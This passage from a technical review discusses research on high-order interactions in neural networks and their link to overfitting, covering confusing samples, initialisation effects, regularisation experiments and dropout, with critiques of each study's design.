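They also added random noise to a trained network's parameters and, separately, small adversarial changes to its inputs. The resulting changes in the interactions again formed a spindle, which grew with the size of the disturbance. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because almost any irregular disturbance of the outputs would produce a peak in the middle. The experiments don't show that interactions learned from accidents of the training data have the same pattern.

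To separate the two groups in a real network, the researchers fit the sum of a declining curve and a spindle to the total strength at each order. They adjust four parameters and assume the spindle's positive and negative halves are equal. The fitting errors were small. But the method only divides up totals, so it cannot show whether any particular interaction generalises, as the researchers acknowledge. The two-network test can classify individual interactions, so applying both methods to the same network would show whether the spindle consists of the interactions that fail to generalise.

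### Confusing samples

Late in training, high-order interactions do not appear equally in all inputs. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* reports that they appear mainly in a few inputs, which the researchers call confusing samples. To identify them, the researchers calculated each input's average order:

average order = Σ_k k · J_k / Σ_k J_k

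where J_k is the total strength of interactions of order k. A high average marks a confusing sample.

Confusing samples overlap only partly with hard samples, the ones with the highest loss. Some hard samples have few interactions of any kind, so the network has little evidence for the correct class. The network classifies some confusing samples confidently because many low-order effects outweigh the high-order ones that cancel each other.

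The researchers compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An image with a high average interaction order in one network often had a low one in the other, even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. This supports the link between high orders and overfitting, because an image that one network can classify using simple interactions does not require the complex ones that another network uses.

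Next, they looked for the cause by copying the early layers of a trained network into new ones. For a 56-layer image classifier, they copied the first nine layers:

| What the two networks had in common | What differed | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial later layers | Early layers | Mostly different |
| Early layers and initial later layers | Training data | More similar |
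| Early layers and training data | Initial later layers | Similar |
| Early layers and training data | Architecture above the early layers | Similar |

In a further test with different training data, sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar. The researchers conclude that the random starting values of the early layers largely determine which inputs become confusing, because training changes these layers less easily than later ones.

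The measurement may exaggerate this result. For images, the researchers masked the features of patches inside the network rather than the patches themselves. Masking therefore removes the same features from two networks only if they share the layers below that point; otherwise, their input variables differ. Masking the original pixels would show how much of the effect remains. Repeating the extraction on a single network would also be a useful control.

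### Does removing high-order interactions help?

All the evidence so far is correlational. High-order interactions grow as networks overfit, but they could be a side effect of memorising examples and do little harm to predictions on new data.

He and colleagues tested this by subtracting the non-generalisable effects from a network's output and recalculating its loss. The gap between training and test loss shrank considerably, mainly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. They conclude that these interactions cause overfitting.

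The result supports the narrower conclusion that the non-generalisable effects helped the network fit its training examples, but that removing them did not improve its predictions on new ones. This could happen if, for example, the effects add up to +3 on a typical training example but cancel to about 0 on a typical test example.

The design also makes the gap likely to shrink. The procedure keeps effects that agree with a second network, which was trained on the correct answers for the test examples but not for the training examples. Even with this advantage, the test loss barely improved. The experiment by He and colleagues also removed interactions for failing to generalise, whatever their order, so it does not show what happens when only high-order interactions are removed.

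*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* reports a different intervention, which adds training losses that favour small or large contexts. The networks trained to favour small contexts fitted their training data less closely but had a smaller gap between training and test loss. The table shows the test loss for two networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, calculated by adding the reported gap to the training loss.

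| Context size favoured | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1.85 | 1.98 |
| None (normal training) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
| Large | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Favouring small contexts reduced the test loss in all four cases, by about a third on Tiny-ImageNet. But the researchers describe the networks' final test accuracies as "surprisingly close", and AlexNet's accuracy on small photographs fell slightly with this change.

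Networks with similar accuracy can have different losses because loss also depends on confidence. If a network assigns the correct class a probability of 1% and predicts another, its loss on that example is 4.6. If it assigns the correct class 40% and still predicts another, the loss is 0.9. The small-context networks may therefore make about as many mistakes as the others, but less confidently. The extra loss directly rewards uncertain predictions, so it could have this effect without changing which patterns the network relies on. Comparing it with an ordinary penalty on confidence would show whether it does more than reduce confidence. The intervention also targets context size, not interaction order.

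Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, comes closer to targeting interaction order. If it switches off each input half of the time, two inputs are both present in 25% of steps, but six are all present in only 1.6%. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) shows that dropout reduces the effective learning rate of higher-order interactions, so the network learns simpler functions first. The best dropout rate was high for data without important interactions and lower for data with them, so suppressing interactions can help or harm depending on whether the task needs them.

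### When the correct rule has a high order

Some tasks, such as parity, password checks and recognising the DNA binding site CACGTG, require high-order interactions. A network that learns only low-order interactions will underfit these tasks.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small network with ten input variables to output 1 when every variable in a chosen set was present, and 0 otherwise. When the set was small, the network learned the rule directly. When it was large, the network first learned low-order interactions, then higher-order ones, and later gradually removed the low-order interactions it had learned by mistake.

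It makes sense that the network learns low-order interactions first, because each variable alone weakly predicts the answer. If the rule requires six variables, the answer is always 0 when a given variable is missing and is 1 in one of 32 cases when it is present. A low-order approximation therefore reduces the error before the network finds the full combination.

Zhou and colleagues see the detour as one reason high-order interactions are less likely to generalise. But they trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, so they had no unseen inputs to test generalisation on. In this task the low-order interactions were the mistakes, and stopping training early would have preserved them. The two-network test could also give the wrong answer here, because two partly trained networks would probably make the same low-order mistakes and the test would count these as generalisable.

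None of these interventions changes only the order of a network's interactions and then measures accuracy on new data. An experiment could do this with two tasks, one whose correct rule uses pairs of features and one whose rule uses sets of six, with some wrong labels added to both. During training, a penalty would reduce the Harsanyi dividends of randomly chosen sets of six. Computing each dividend takes 64 masked outputs. Control networks would get an equally strong penalty on pairs. If high orders are harmful only when the task does not need them, the penalty on sets of six should improve test accuracy on the first task and reduce it on the second.
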